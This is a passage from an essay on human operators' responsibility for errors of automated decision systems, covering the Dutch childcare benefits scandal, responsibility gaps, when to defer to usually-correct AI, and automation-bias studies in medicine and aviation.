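She describes two difficulties with this. The "Demandingness Problem" is that most employees cannot find the faults in an information system. An official might notice that a program misrepresents her field, for example because it has no category for a common type of household. But she is very unlikely to find a bug or a fault that appears only when several systems interact, since even the designers cannot rule these out. She could ask an expert to inspect the system, but she would have no way to assess the expert's report. Van den Hoven's rule of proportion adds to the difficulty because it requires the most thorough inquiry into the systems whose mistakes would be most serious, and these are often the hardest to inspect.

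The "Source of the Error Problem" arises because an information system passes on both data that people entered and results that the program computed, and the operator may be unable to tell them apart. A junior employee who had to vouch for everything on her screen would have to vouch for her superiors' data too, and might have to look for deliberate falsehoods in it. Rooksby considers this an unfair political burden on someone with little power.

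She therefore argues that the duty to secure good conditions falls first on the group. When people agree to do a task together, each takes on part of it. If one of them fails, the others have a joint duty to do that person's part, and no single member has to do it until they decide who will. The same applies to supervision, which the group can assign to a manager or an independent reviewer. At LaGuardia, for instance, a controller might have asked for transponders on the fire trucks but could not have fitted them herself.

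Rooksby somewhat overstates her disagreement with van den Hoven, who already holds that "relevant others" share the duty. They still disagree about the operator's part in it. Van den Hoven thinks anyone with a task automatically has the corresponding meta-task responsibility. Rooksby thinks a group member has an external meta-task responsibility only if the group assigns it to her, and that nobody can hold her accountable for failing to do the impossible.

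A scandal over childcare benefits in the Netherlands shows what can happen when employees do try to meet this duty. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of fraud. Officials manually examined the applications that scored above 0.8 and some of the highest-scoring ones below that. Sattlegger and colleagues report that officials saw only the total score, with no reasons for it. Non-Dutch nationality increased an applicant's score until October 2018.

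An investigation could force a family to repay up to five years of benefits because of minor errors such as a missing signature. The authorities automatically labelled anyone who had to repay more than €3,000 as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which ruled out paying in instalments. Between 25,000 and 35,000 people received this label from 2012 to 2019, and 94% of the labels turned out to be wrong. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal.

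Sattlegger and colleagues describe the officials as epistemically enslaved and argue that they had a duty to raise concerns. Officials did raise them, and a manager noted their "resistance" to the procedure and their feeling that they could do nothing for the people affected. The department's legal advice was that the authorities were merely implementing existing law. The concerns remained unresolved.

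This supports Rooksby's view that individual employees often lack the power to secure the conditions they need. It also shows that better information about the model would have solved only part of the problem. The officials did not need to understand a risk score to see that five years' repayment for a missing signature was harsh, so in that part of the procedure they were limited more by a lack of freedom than by a lack of knowledge.

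Rooksby proposes that employers give people extra time for any supervisory duties, and more training so they can make the best use of whatever discretion they have. She also recommends ways of reporting problems, including internal ombudsmen, open-door policies and anonymous complaints centres. She takes the idea of an "informatization review" whenever new executive rules are introduced from the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis. The Dutch officials' experience suggests that, in addition, whoever receives a complaint should have the duty and the power to act on it.

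### When nobody seems to be responsible

Rooksby admits that giving the duty to the group may leave "no obvious candidate" to answer for a disaster, but calls this a different sort of problem. The problem is more pressing on the view of Sattlegger and colleagues, who hold that only individual humans can be morally responsible, including when they act for an organisation in their official role. They conclude that they cannot satisfactorily divide responsibility for the harm in the childcare case among individuals. If the main duty belongs to an organisation, organisations cannot be morally responsible, and every individual has a good excuse, then nobody is responsible.

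Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a term that Andreas Matthias applied to learning machines in 2004. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of software development with AI agents, summarises his idea that an operator who cannot fully predict a system's behaviour does not meet the conditions for responsibility, and that the machine cannot bear responsibility either. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) uses a more detailed classification by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci. In a culpability gap, there is nobody to blame. In gaps of moral and public accountability, nobody can explain why the harm happened. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent it.

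Meta-task responsibility mainly remedies the last of these, since it requires people to make sure in advance that somebody can prevent harm. Even if it succeeds, there won't always be someone to blame, because accidents can still happen when everyone has done their part.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that responsibility gaps matter much less than many philosophers think, because AI systems are not agents and whoever starts one makes the last human decision without which the harm would not have happened. The paper applies this to the philosopher Robert Sparrow's well-known example of a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. It concludes that the commander remains open to blame because the relation of control between human and machine still holds.

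This is fairly persuasive for the commander, who can foresee that such a weapon may sometimes kill the wrong person and can choose to leave it off. It is less persuasive for the official with the Friday payments, who presses the button that releases them on a manager's orders, without knowing that the list is wrong. Pressing the button gives her a causal role in the harm without giving her knowledge or freedom. The people who wrote the rules and approved the program may not have pressed any button that day.

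Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm from AI usually leaves too many responsible people to deal with easily, rather than too few. On this view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if she was not at fault. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver would be callous to dismiss the death as nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to ask what happened and what precautions he took. His answer can be short, perhaps only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

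Kiener extends this to self-driving cars. Carol writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect clear conditions, but the software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear weather. Dan, the owner, has bought fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Both Carol and Dan have to answer for it, and neither can avoid this by blaming the other. Their causal contributions may affect how strong the obligation is, but not whether they have one.

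Kiener does not discuss van den Hoven's argument, but this view offers a good reply to step 2. An enslaved operator cannot give the grounds for the system's report, so she could not account for her action if that required giving them. But she can say why she relied on the system and what she did to guard against mistakes, and she can acknowledge the people she harmed. Kiener explicitly denies that answering requires a detailed or sophisticated explanation. Because evidence of due care can avert blame, an operator may have to answer for a harm without deserving blame for it.

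The fairest general verdict seems to be that an operator who could not check the system should answer for her part in the harm. She deserves blame only if her act was doubtful even on the information she had, as with the French police, or if she neglected an inquiry she could reasonably have made beforehand. Van den Hoven might object that this sets the standard for an answer too low, since he wanted people to account for their actions on the basis of their own thinking. An operator could say "I did my best" whether she had thought hard about the system's limits or not at all. But that is a reason to ask more about what she did beforehand, and we would ask such questions only of a responsible agent.

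Part of the disagreement is about what responsibility means. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, argue that the debate parallels older disputes over reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who thinks being responsible means deserving resentment will find more cases where no one is responsible than someone who thinks it means owing an answer.

### Operators who take the blame

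In practice, people may not separate answering for harm from being to blame for it as carefully as Kiener does. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds this pattern in explanations of the Chernobyl disaster and the crash of Air France flight 447. The plane's autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way that its certification process recognised, which left the pilots as the only recognised source of failure. The paper predicts that, likewise, if a medical chatbot recommends a medicine that could harm the patient, the nurse whose job is now to be "the human in the loop" will take the blame for not catching it.

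A crumple zone can exist even if the operator made a mistake, because the question is how much of the blame belongs to other people. The crumple zone may also affect how operators see themselves. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research suggesting that operators blame themselves disproportionately for failures but share credit for successes with the team.

*The Accountability Vacuum*, a 2026 article on AIhub, adds that operators continually do corrective work that prevents failures, and that the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. If so, the good record that makes a system hard to overrule may be partly the operators' work.

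*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth in which the role of human reviewers is disputed. Families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict denied care that physicians had approved. They also allege that the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. The case was still open in April 2026.

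If UnitedHealth's account is correct, the reviewers had formal authority over each decision, but how well they could use it would depend on how much time they had, what they could see and what happened to reviewers who disagreed with the tool. Sattlegger and colleagues discuss "agency laundering", in which people distance themselves from a morally suspect decision by attributing it to an automated process. An organisation could also do the reverse and protect itself and its software by attributing the decision to an employee who had no real chance to change it.

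Killoran and Park suggest treating public blame of AI systems as evidence of what went wrong. They interpret a complaint such as "I couldn't change what it decided" as a sign that a system's design has taken too much authority away from people. An operator's excuse can also be evidence. When the Friday official says she could not check the list, she is defending her conduct, but she is also reporting a fault in her workplace that the next official will face.

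Operators have an interest in making such excuses, so investigators need a way to test them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logs that record both the decision and what the operator could see when she approved it. For a Dutch benefits official, such a log would have shown a risk score and no reasons for it.

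## When should a person defer to a system that is usually right?

Rooksby's tower worker, who acted on the system's report without believing it, can defend herself by pointing to the system's record. Her defence relies on deference, accepting a source's judgement because it is the source's, in place of or against one's own. Some philosophers think that a person who recognises a better judge should go further and believe what that judge believes.

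### The argument from track records

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the argument for this view while asking when people should obey political authorities. In one of his examples, an investor has an adviser who is right more often than he is about when to sell shares. If he always follows her advice, he makes exactly as many mistakes as she does. If he follows it only when it seems right to him, he still makes some of his own mistakes. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the debate, quotes Raz's conclusion that when he endorses the authority's judgement, "my rate of mistakes declines and equals that of the authority". So the investor should practise pre-emption, which means letting the adviser's judgement replace his own reasons instead of weighing it together with them.

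The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from action to belief in a 2012 book, and she answers its critics in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski, 2014). In her view, if an authority believes a proposition p, I have a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". Someone is an authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. I need not forget my own reasons, but my belief should no longer rest on them. Zagzebski thinks that even a satellite navigation system can be an authority, though a person's authority is stronger because it involves trust between people.

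The philosopher Arnon Keren objected that the investor can only sell or not sell, while a believer can also suspend judgement. Someone who disagrees with an authority could sometimes suspend judgement, giving up a chance of being right to avoid being wrong. Zagzebski replies that the authority can suspend judgement too, and that a person will still do best by withholding belief whenever the authority does. This reply works for a weather forecaster who admits when she can't predict tomorrow's weather, but it works less well for a system that gives an answer in every case, however weak its evidence.

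In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the argument for deferring to AI. He calls a system an "artificial epistemic authority" if it is reliably better placed than its user to find the truth in some field. According to "AI Preemptionism", the user should replace her own reasons with such a system's output. Lange thinks this has even more appeal than deferring to human experts, because some systems are more accurate in narrow fields and do not get tired. He adds that they are free from social and economic pressure, although the companies that build them are not.

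Lange argues that a machine can be an authority without having beliefs, because some systems plainly play this role already. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) also defends the idea that AI can be a source of epistemic authority, without claiming that it is an expert. The track-record argument depends only on whether the person or the system makes fewer mistakes, not on whether the system can be an authority.

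### Three objections and an alternative

Lange nevertheless rejects AI Preemptionism. He takes three objections from the older debate about human authorities and argues that each is stronger when the authority is an AI.

He worries first about uncritical deference. No authority has considered everything, so a layperson may have a good reason that the authority lacks. Jäger retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński about his time as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński planned to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by a different route, gave no reason and took off. Bocheński followed him without knowing whether the instructor had considered the reasons for the original plan. Lange argues that users of an AI system are especially likely to assume that it has already considered their reasons, because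 its general success makes it look infallible.

Entrenchment is the danger that someone who has picked a bad authority will never find out. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey raised this problem about people who grow up among extremists and choose their authorities accordingly. Jäger answers that an extremist leader is not in a better position to know, and so is not an authority, but he admits that this does not help people who pick the wrong one. According to Lange, AI systems can entrench errors more subtly because they may also shape what their users see, and because they show none of the hesitation or self-doubt that helps us notice when a person doesn't know enough. This seems more true of a news feed than of a radar display, which does not influence what a controller reads outside work.

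The remaining objection is that people who pre-empt lose their own grounds for belief. If a doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis but stops relying on them because a program has produced its own diagnosis, her belief loses the support those reasons gave it. She could at least partly reconstruct a human colleague's reasoning, but an opaque program may give her only the answer. Lange calls the result "epistemic dependence without epistemic understanding". This would be a loss even if the program never made a mistake, and if it does make one, she is less able to notice it.

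Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which an authority's judgement is one weighty reason among the reasons a person has. He gives four grounds on which a user should withhold or reconsider deference. The examples here are invented:

| Ground | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain mismatch | The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system | A hospital uses a program on children, but its makers tested it only on adults |
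| Signs of unreliability | Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | The program has missed the same kind of fracture three times this month |
| Conflicting authority | A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | A senior radiologist reads the scan differently |
| New evidence | The user has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not consider | The patient mentions a medicine that is missing from her record |

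Each of these is a defeater, information that removes or weakens the justification for relying on an output. Some defeaters, such as the radiologist's reading, are evidence that the answer is wrong. Others, such as the repeated fractures, give the user less reason to trust the answer without being evidence that it is wrong. Lange's rule ends with "Otherwise, U defers", meaning that the user (U) defers if there is no defeater.

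### Does "otherwise defer" differ from pre-emption?

The difference is smaller than the names make it sound, because defenders of pre-emption already allow exceptions. Zagzebski says that if your doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills a day, you should stop treating her as an authority. Thomas Grundmann, another defender, lets laypeople reject an expert's claim if other authorities disagree, if the expert has made a logical mistake, or if the claim has false implications in another field. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, defends a restricted version, much like Lange's rule, on which one may rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

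Three of Lange's four grounds fit this view. Grundmann's list includes conflicting authorities, as well as logical mistakes and false implications, which are signs of unreliability. Domain mismatch follows from the idea of an authority, since nobody is an authority on everything.

On a clear day, both accounts let the tower worker trust her eyes when she sees a plane, though new evidence of this kind is where they might really have disagreed. Pre-emption seems to require her to set the sighting aside, but Grundmann and his co-author Jan Constantin make room for such cases. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet. They say he may trust his eyes because looking is at least as good a method as the astronomer's, so the question no longer belongs to her special field. Jäger points out that,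 oddly, if the layperson does see the comet, the astronomer apparently loses her authority at the moment he confirms her prediction. This is a good objection to their explanation, but it doesn't change what the tower worker should do.

Lange's fourth ground is also narrower than a total evidence view suggests. On that view, every reason counts, so a doctor's own reading of a scan should count for something even when the program has analysed the same scan. Lange's rule does not allow her to act on that reading, because the program has already considered the scan, so she has to defer, as she would under pre-emption.

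The remaining difference is that Lange's user must keep forming her own view, whereas someone who pre-empts can stop thinking about the case once she has decided whom to trust. Without her own view, Lange's user would not notice when she knew something the system did not. He argues that forming one protects her expertise and gives a reason for human control that does not depend on moral or political values. It is uncertain whether people can keep this up. In later work on therapy chatbots, Lange (2026) leaves open whether measured deference is stable over time, since users tend to treat the chatbot more and more like a person.

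Lackey (2016) argues in *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* that we should neither always add an authority's view to our own reasons nor always replace our reasons with it. An operator would then need to tell which cases call for which, and when she should defer to the system depends almost entirely on how well she can do so.

### What the final say is worth

Suppose a system and a person each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The system is right 90% of the time and the person 80%. Their errors are independent, so the person is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong.

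| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 720 | 80 |
| **Person wrong** | 180 | 20 |

There are only two possible answers, so they disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. That happens in 260 cases, and the system is right in 180 of these. Now give the person the final say. If the two agree, she keeps the shared answer, which means that the 20 cases where both are wrong stay wrong whatever she does. The rest depends on how she handles the disagreements:

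| What she does when they disagree | Errors in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| Always defers | 100 |
| Always overrules | 200 |
| Tosses a coin | 150 |
| Overrules only on a warning sign | 70 |

The warning sign could be anything that tends to accompany the system's mistakes, such as a blurred image or an unusual type of patient. Suppose it appears in 50 of the 80 disagreements where the system is wrong, and in 20 of the 180 where it is right. If she overrules the system only when she sees the sign, she corrects 50 errors and introduces 20 new ones, so the total number of errors falls from 100 to 70.

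Raz is right about the coin-tosser, who does worse than the system because she defers to it only some of the time. But the person who uses the sign does better than the system, even though her own judgement is wrong twice as often. Raz overlooks her because he assumes that her judgement is equally good in every case. Having the final say is useful only to the extent that she can tell when the system is likely to be wrong. She doesn't need to be better than the system overall or to understand how it works.

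Each correct overruling removes an error and each mistaken one adds one, so overruling improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrulings are correct. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) prove this in general form in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*. If the system is more accurate than the person, and the person keeps the answer whenever both agree, the combination is more accurate than either alone if and only if most of the overrulings are right. They connect this with psychologist Paul Meehl's "broken leg" cases. A formula may predict very reliably that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but someone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Meehl's followers worried that people see too many broken legs, which in the example would mean seeing the sign too often in the 180 cases.

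Campagner and colleagues report counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw a system's output and then made a final decision. In four studies the system was more accurate than the clinicians, and in all four, clinicians who overruled it were wrong most of the time. For example, radiologists reading knee scans kept their own answer against the system's 440 times and were wrong 238 of those times. Their final decisions were right in 77% of cases, while always deferring to the system would have been right in 80%. In the other three studies, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the system from the start, and their final decisions were more accurate than either their initial diagnoses or the system's output.

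Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong system can discourage people from correcting it. That may be so, but arithmetic could explain some of the pattern. Suppose developers improve the system in the example until it is right in 99% of cases, while the person and her warning sign stay the same. Now the system is wrong in only 8 disagreements and right in 198. The sign appears at the same rates as before, in 5 of the 8 and 22 of the 198. If she still overrules the system whenever she sees it, she corrects 5 errors and adds 22, raising the total from 10 to 27. She is no worse at her job, but her habit now causes more mistakes than it prevents. To be useful again, she would need a much more selective sign, and with so few errors to learn from, she would take a long time to find one.

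The example also slightly favours the total evidence view. When the person and the system agree, they are right in 720 of 740 cases, or about 97%, compared with 90% for the system alone. Someone who set her own judgement aside completely would have no reason to be more confident when the two agree. Jäger reports a similar argument by Katherine Dormandy, who holds that an authority's belief and an independent reason of one's own support a claim better than the authority's belief alone. But this added support depends on the person and the system making their errors independently. If she looks at the system's answer before forming her own, or if both learned from the same flawed textbook, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

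### When nobody can tell on the spot

Without the warning sign, the 260 disagreements all look alike to the person, and the system is right in 69% of them. She may still have the authority to overrule the system, but she has no good way to use that authority.

Van den Hoven's recent work is about people in this position. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025), in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*, discuss clinicians who use learned models in life-critical care. They call a clinician's dependence harmful when she cannot assess an output on the spot and is therefore morally obliged to comply with it. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

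1. The clinician cannot assess, there and then, whether the system's recommendation is sound.
2. If she ignores the recommendation, she takes a moral risk, because the patient may suffer for it.
3. Since she cannot assess the recommendation, she cannot justify taking that risk at the time.
4. She therefore has a moral obligation to comply.

A doctor on a night shift might feel uneasy when a program recommends a higher dose of a drug, but be unable to say why. If she ignored the program and the patient died, she could point only to her unease. Hospital rules allow her to refuse, but she would feel morally obliged to comply. Lange's rule also requires her to comply, because she cannot establish any of his four grounds in the time she has and must "otherwise defer".

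Deferring to a system that is usually right is not obviously wrong. A pilot in cloud has to trust the instruments over her own sense of balance, and we would blame her if she did not. Medicine has also long relied on treatments that worked for reasons nobody understood. *The Deception of Certainty* (Funer, 2022) discusses an argument of this kind by the philosopher Alex John London, whose examples include aspirin and lithium. *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Holm, 2023) examines the opposing "Explanation View", on which clinicians may use an opaque system's output only if they have access to an explanation of it. But if a doctor overrules the system without any sign that it is wrong, more of her patients will come to harm, and few of them would want her to do that for the sake of her intellectual autonomy.

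A doctor who prescribes aspirin without knowing how it works still has to judge whether the patient needs it, whereas a system that recommends treatments takes over some of that judgement. The comparison with aspirin is therefore imperfect, but it still shows that complying with something one cannot explain is not in itself wrong.

The third step of the argument is more doubtful, because a person can sometimes justify ignoring a report that she cannot assess. If a display shows a clear runway and a controller faintly doubts it, she can justify keeping a truck waiting, because a short delay matters far less than a collision. The same doubt would not justify sending the truck across a runway that the display showed as occupied. When one option is clearly safer, she has a duty to comply with warnings but not with reassurances. Waiting is the practical counterpart of Keren's third option, suspending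 judgement. The duty to comply applies in full only when both options are dangerous, as with a drug that may save the patient or kill him.

Having a good reason to overrule the system is also different from being able to prove it wrong. In the numerical example, the warning sign prevents 30 errors. Suppose the person sees the sign, but her hospital lets her overrule the system only if she can prove on the spot that it is wrong. She can't, because the sign is only a tendency and misleads her in 20 cases out of 70. So she complies every time, and the hospital gets 100 errors instead of 70. Here the duty to comply does harm patients, and the harm comes from the hospital's standard of proof rather than from her lack of knowledge.

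Complying with the system therefore seems to be good practice if someone has properly tested it on cases like this one and nobody could reasonably have given the operator a better way to check it. If either condition fails, she may still be right to comply, but somebody else has probably done wrong by putting her in that position. It would also be wrong for the hospital to tell patients that a doctor independently checks every recommendation if she has no way to do so. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven also look for the remedy in workplace design rather than in braver clinicians.

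### A blood clot and three rules

Doctors may have much stronger grounds for disagreeing with a system than a vague unease. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, describe a case they drafted with the help of clinical experts. A 75-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Untreated clots in the lung can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not need treatment, and blood thinners could cause serious bleeding. Clinical guidelines give no definite answer.

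An imaginary system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a patient. The hospital has used it for more than five years, and it performs about as well as human clinicians. Dr. Parker, who is experienced, would give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient seems stable and is afraid of blood thinners after bad experiences.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma find three rules for such disagreements in the literature and in official guidance, and they criticise all of them.

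Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with a superior system's, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred medicine. They allow that a doctor's practical know-how may sometimes excuse her for departing from the system's verdict. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma reply that this treats her know-how as second-rate from the start. They also think it is too hasty to infer that a system is an expert from its performance, which they say researchers often exaggerate. The system PE-TER can compare this patient with many similar ones, but Dr. Parker can see how the patient is doing and listen to the patient's fears.

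One policy is to overrule the system whenever one disagrees with it. Hardly anyone defends this policy, and it is the worst one in the numerical example. Guidelines from the World Health Organization, the American Medical Association and others require that a human be able to override an AI system, but they mostly give Dr. Parker this power without telling her to use it in every disagreement, as Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma acknowledge. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma object that such guidelines do not specify when to override a system, and that people can do so wrongly. They cite the 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, an English theme park, in which five people suffered serious injuries after staff overrode a computerised safety system. This is a fair criticism of the guidelines as advice to Dr. Parker.

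Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that a second doctor should give an opinion when a system's diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with a system. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma object that a patient with a clot may not be able to wait, and that the second doctor may suggest yet another treatment. They add that Kempt and Nagel treat agreement between doctor and system as unproblematic, even though both may be wrong.

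The third rule, getting a second opinion when doctor and system disagree, does better in this example than its critics suggest. Suppose a second doctor is also right in 80% of cases, makes her errors independently and settles each of the 260 disagreements. She gets 52 of them wrong, which, added to the 20 cases in which the first doctor and the system were both wrong, makes 72 errors, almost as few as with the warning sign. However, the hospital has to pay for 260 extra consultations, and two doctors who trained together will probably share some of their mistakes. The rule also can't correct the 20 errors that the first doctor and the system share, because nobody asks for a second opinion when they agree.

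These calculations assume that each question has a right answer that someone could later look up, but the question dividing Dr. Parker and PE-TER has no such answer. She accepts what the scan shows but disagrees with the system about which danger to avoid. The full dose guards against the clot and close monitoring guards against a bleed, so both recommendations are cautious, as Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma point out. A good record in predicting clots does not make a system an authority on how much risk of bleeding to accept, because that depends partly on what matters to the patient.

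Lange's four grounds do not directly address this problem, because they all concern whether an output is true. They would let Dr. Parker withhold deference here, since PE-TER probably did not account for the patient's fears. But if someone entered those fears in the record, they would no longer be new evidence, and it would still be odd to let the program determine how much they should count. Karlan's *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making* describes a similar problem in hiring. A manager committed to fairness uses a program to filter 250 applications and hires someone who does the job well. The program has succeeded by its own standard, but if it filtered unfairly, she has acted against her values without knowing it. One could treat questions of value as outside a system's domain, which would bring them under Lange's first ground, but users would have to notice that a recommendation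 contains a value judgement.

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma conclude that there should be no standard protocol for all disagreements. They think the three rules wrongly assume that every disagreement needs resolving and that one side must have the authority to resolve it. A disagreement can instead be a sign of real uncertainty, and a reason to repeat a test, look for more evidence or change the plan. For example, PE-TER's recommendation might lead Dr. Parker to choose a short course of blood thinners, which neither she nor the system had recommended at first.

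This is good advice for treatments that come in degrees, provided that the compromise is medically sound. A middle course could expose the patient to bleeding without fully treating the clot. In many jobs there is no middle course, because a truck either crosses the runway or waits. Even Dr. Parker cannot put off the decision for long, since giving no drug tonight is already a decision against PE-TER. But she can reconsider in a few hours if the patient gets worse, and she would have a much weaker case for departing from the system if her decision were final.

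## Do people catch a system's errors, and do they decide better with its help?

In the 1,000-question example, the person with the final say did better than a more accurate system because she overruled it mainly when it was wrong. Psychologists have been testing for more than 30 years whether real operators can do this.

In an early flight simulator test, Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, had pilots deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots followed the advice, while 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist.

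Automation bias means relying on a system's cue, or on the absence of one, when available evidence contradicts it. The pilots who shut down the wrong engine made an error of commission because they acted on a false cue. In an error of omission, the operator fails to act because the system gives no alert. For example, a pilot on autopilot may let the plane drift from its planned altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

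An operator shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to them. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as available if someone trained for the job could recognise it as contradictory. They exclude cases in which the workload or the system's design makes checking unreasonably difficult. A controller who trusts an empty screen in thick fog may therefore be making a mistake, but she is not showing automation bias. She probably is showing it if she could have seen the plane by looking out of the window.

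### Saving effort and trusting too much

Researchers have two main explanations for the bias. One is that people save effort by relying on the system's cue instead of looking at the evidence. The other is that they trust the system more than its performance warrants, so they may follow it even after looking at the evidence.

There is evidence that both effort and attitudes to computers affect whether people catch a system's errors. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that people who believed computers make better decisions were only slightly more likely to make errors of commission, in which they follow a computer against the evidence. Such beliefs had strongly predicted these errors in the team's earlier work, where all the relevant information was easy to get. The team concluded that effort matters more when information is hard to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes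 a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people corrected an AI system's suggestions while labelling data. Participants let more errors pass when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

Jovchevski and colleagues use the two explanations to distinguish weak automation bias from strong. An operator who follows the system without consulting the evidence against it shows weak bias, which they regard as a kind of negligence. An operator who has seen that evidence and follows the system anyway shows strong bias, which they regard as a kind of deference.

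Weak bias is fairly easy to demonstrate. In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing program. In simple scenarios, incorrect advice increased errors of omission by 33.3% and errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because the students looked at less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study that tracked radiologists' eye movements. When the AI had missed a cancer, the share of cancers the radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at those cases.

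Strong bias is harder to prove. Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is an experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight pathology experts each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then with an AI program's estimate. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the program, they adopted a figure that contradicted their own earlier one. The change improved the result 29 times and replaced a correct estimate with an incorrect one 38 times. But the rounds were two weeks apart, so that the experts would not repeat their first answers. An expert who had forgotten her first estimate was not overriding it, and she might have given a different one the second time even without the program.

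Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence from a trust game. Players judged from another player's record whether he would cooperate, then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought he very probably would not cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, and 44% did when advice they believed came from an AI encouraged them to. The same advice from a supposed human expert made no significant difference.

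Even so, counting the correct judgements that people abandoned is not enough to show bias. In the example of the 1,000 questions, someone who always deferred to the system would give up 80 right answers, and an experimenter who looked only at those would diagnose strong automation bias. But the person would also give up 180 wrong answers, so deferring would be sensible. Jovchevski and colleagues reply to a related objection with the case of a loan officer who thinks, without being confident, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. A program labels her high-risk. He knows that its training data contained too few people with incomes like hers, but he follows it because it has usually been right. The example is convincing because his knowledge of the training data is a defeater. It would be better to reserve the term "strong bias" for people who ignore a defeater.

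Neither kind of bias is enslavement in van den Hoven's sense, because a biased operator has usable evidence against the system. Strong bias resembles enslavement more closely, because the operator's own judgement makes no difference to what she does, as with Rooksby's tower worker. An operator with weak bias could free herself by looking at the evidence, but if she goes long enough without looking, she may lose the skill to judge it.

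### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings from what they believed was a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

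| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because no real product was involved. The radiologists also received ten correct suggestions in a row before the errors began, which may have made them less careful.

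Researchers have since run similar trials with language models. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered recommendations. Its leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

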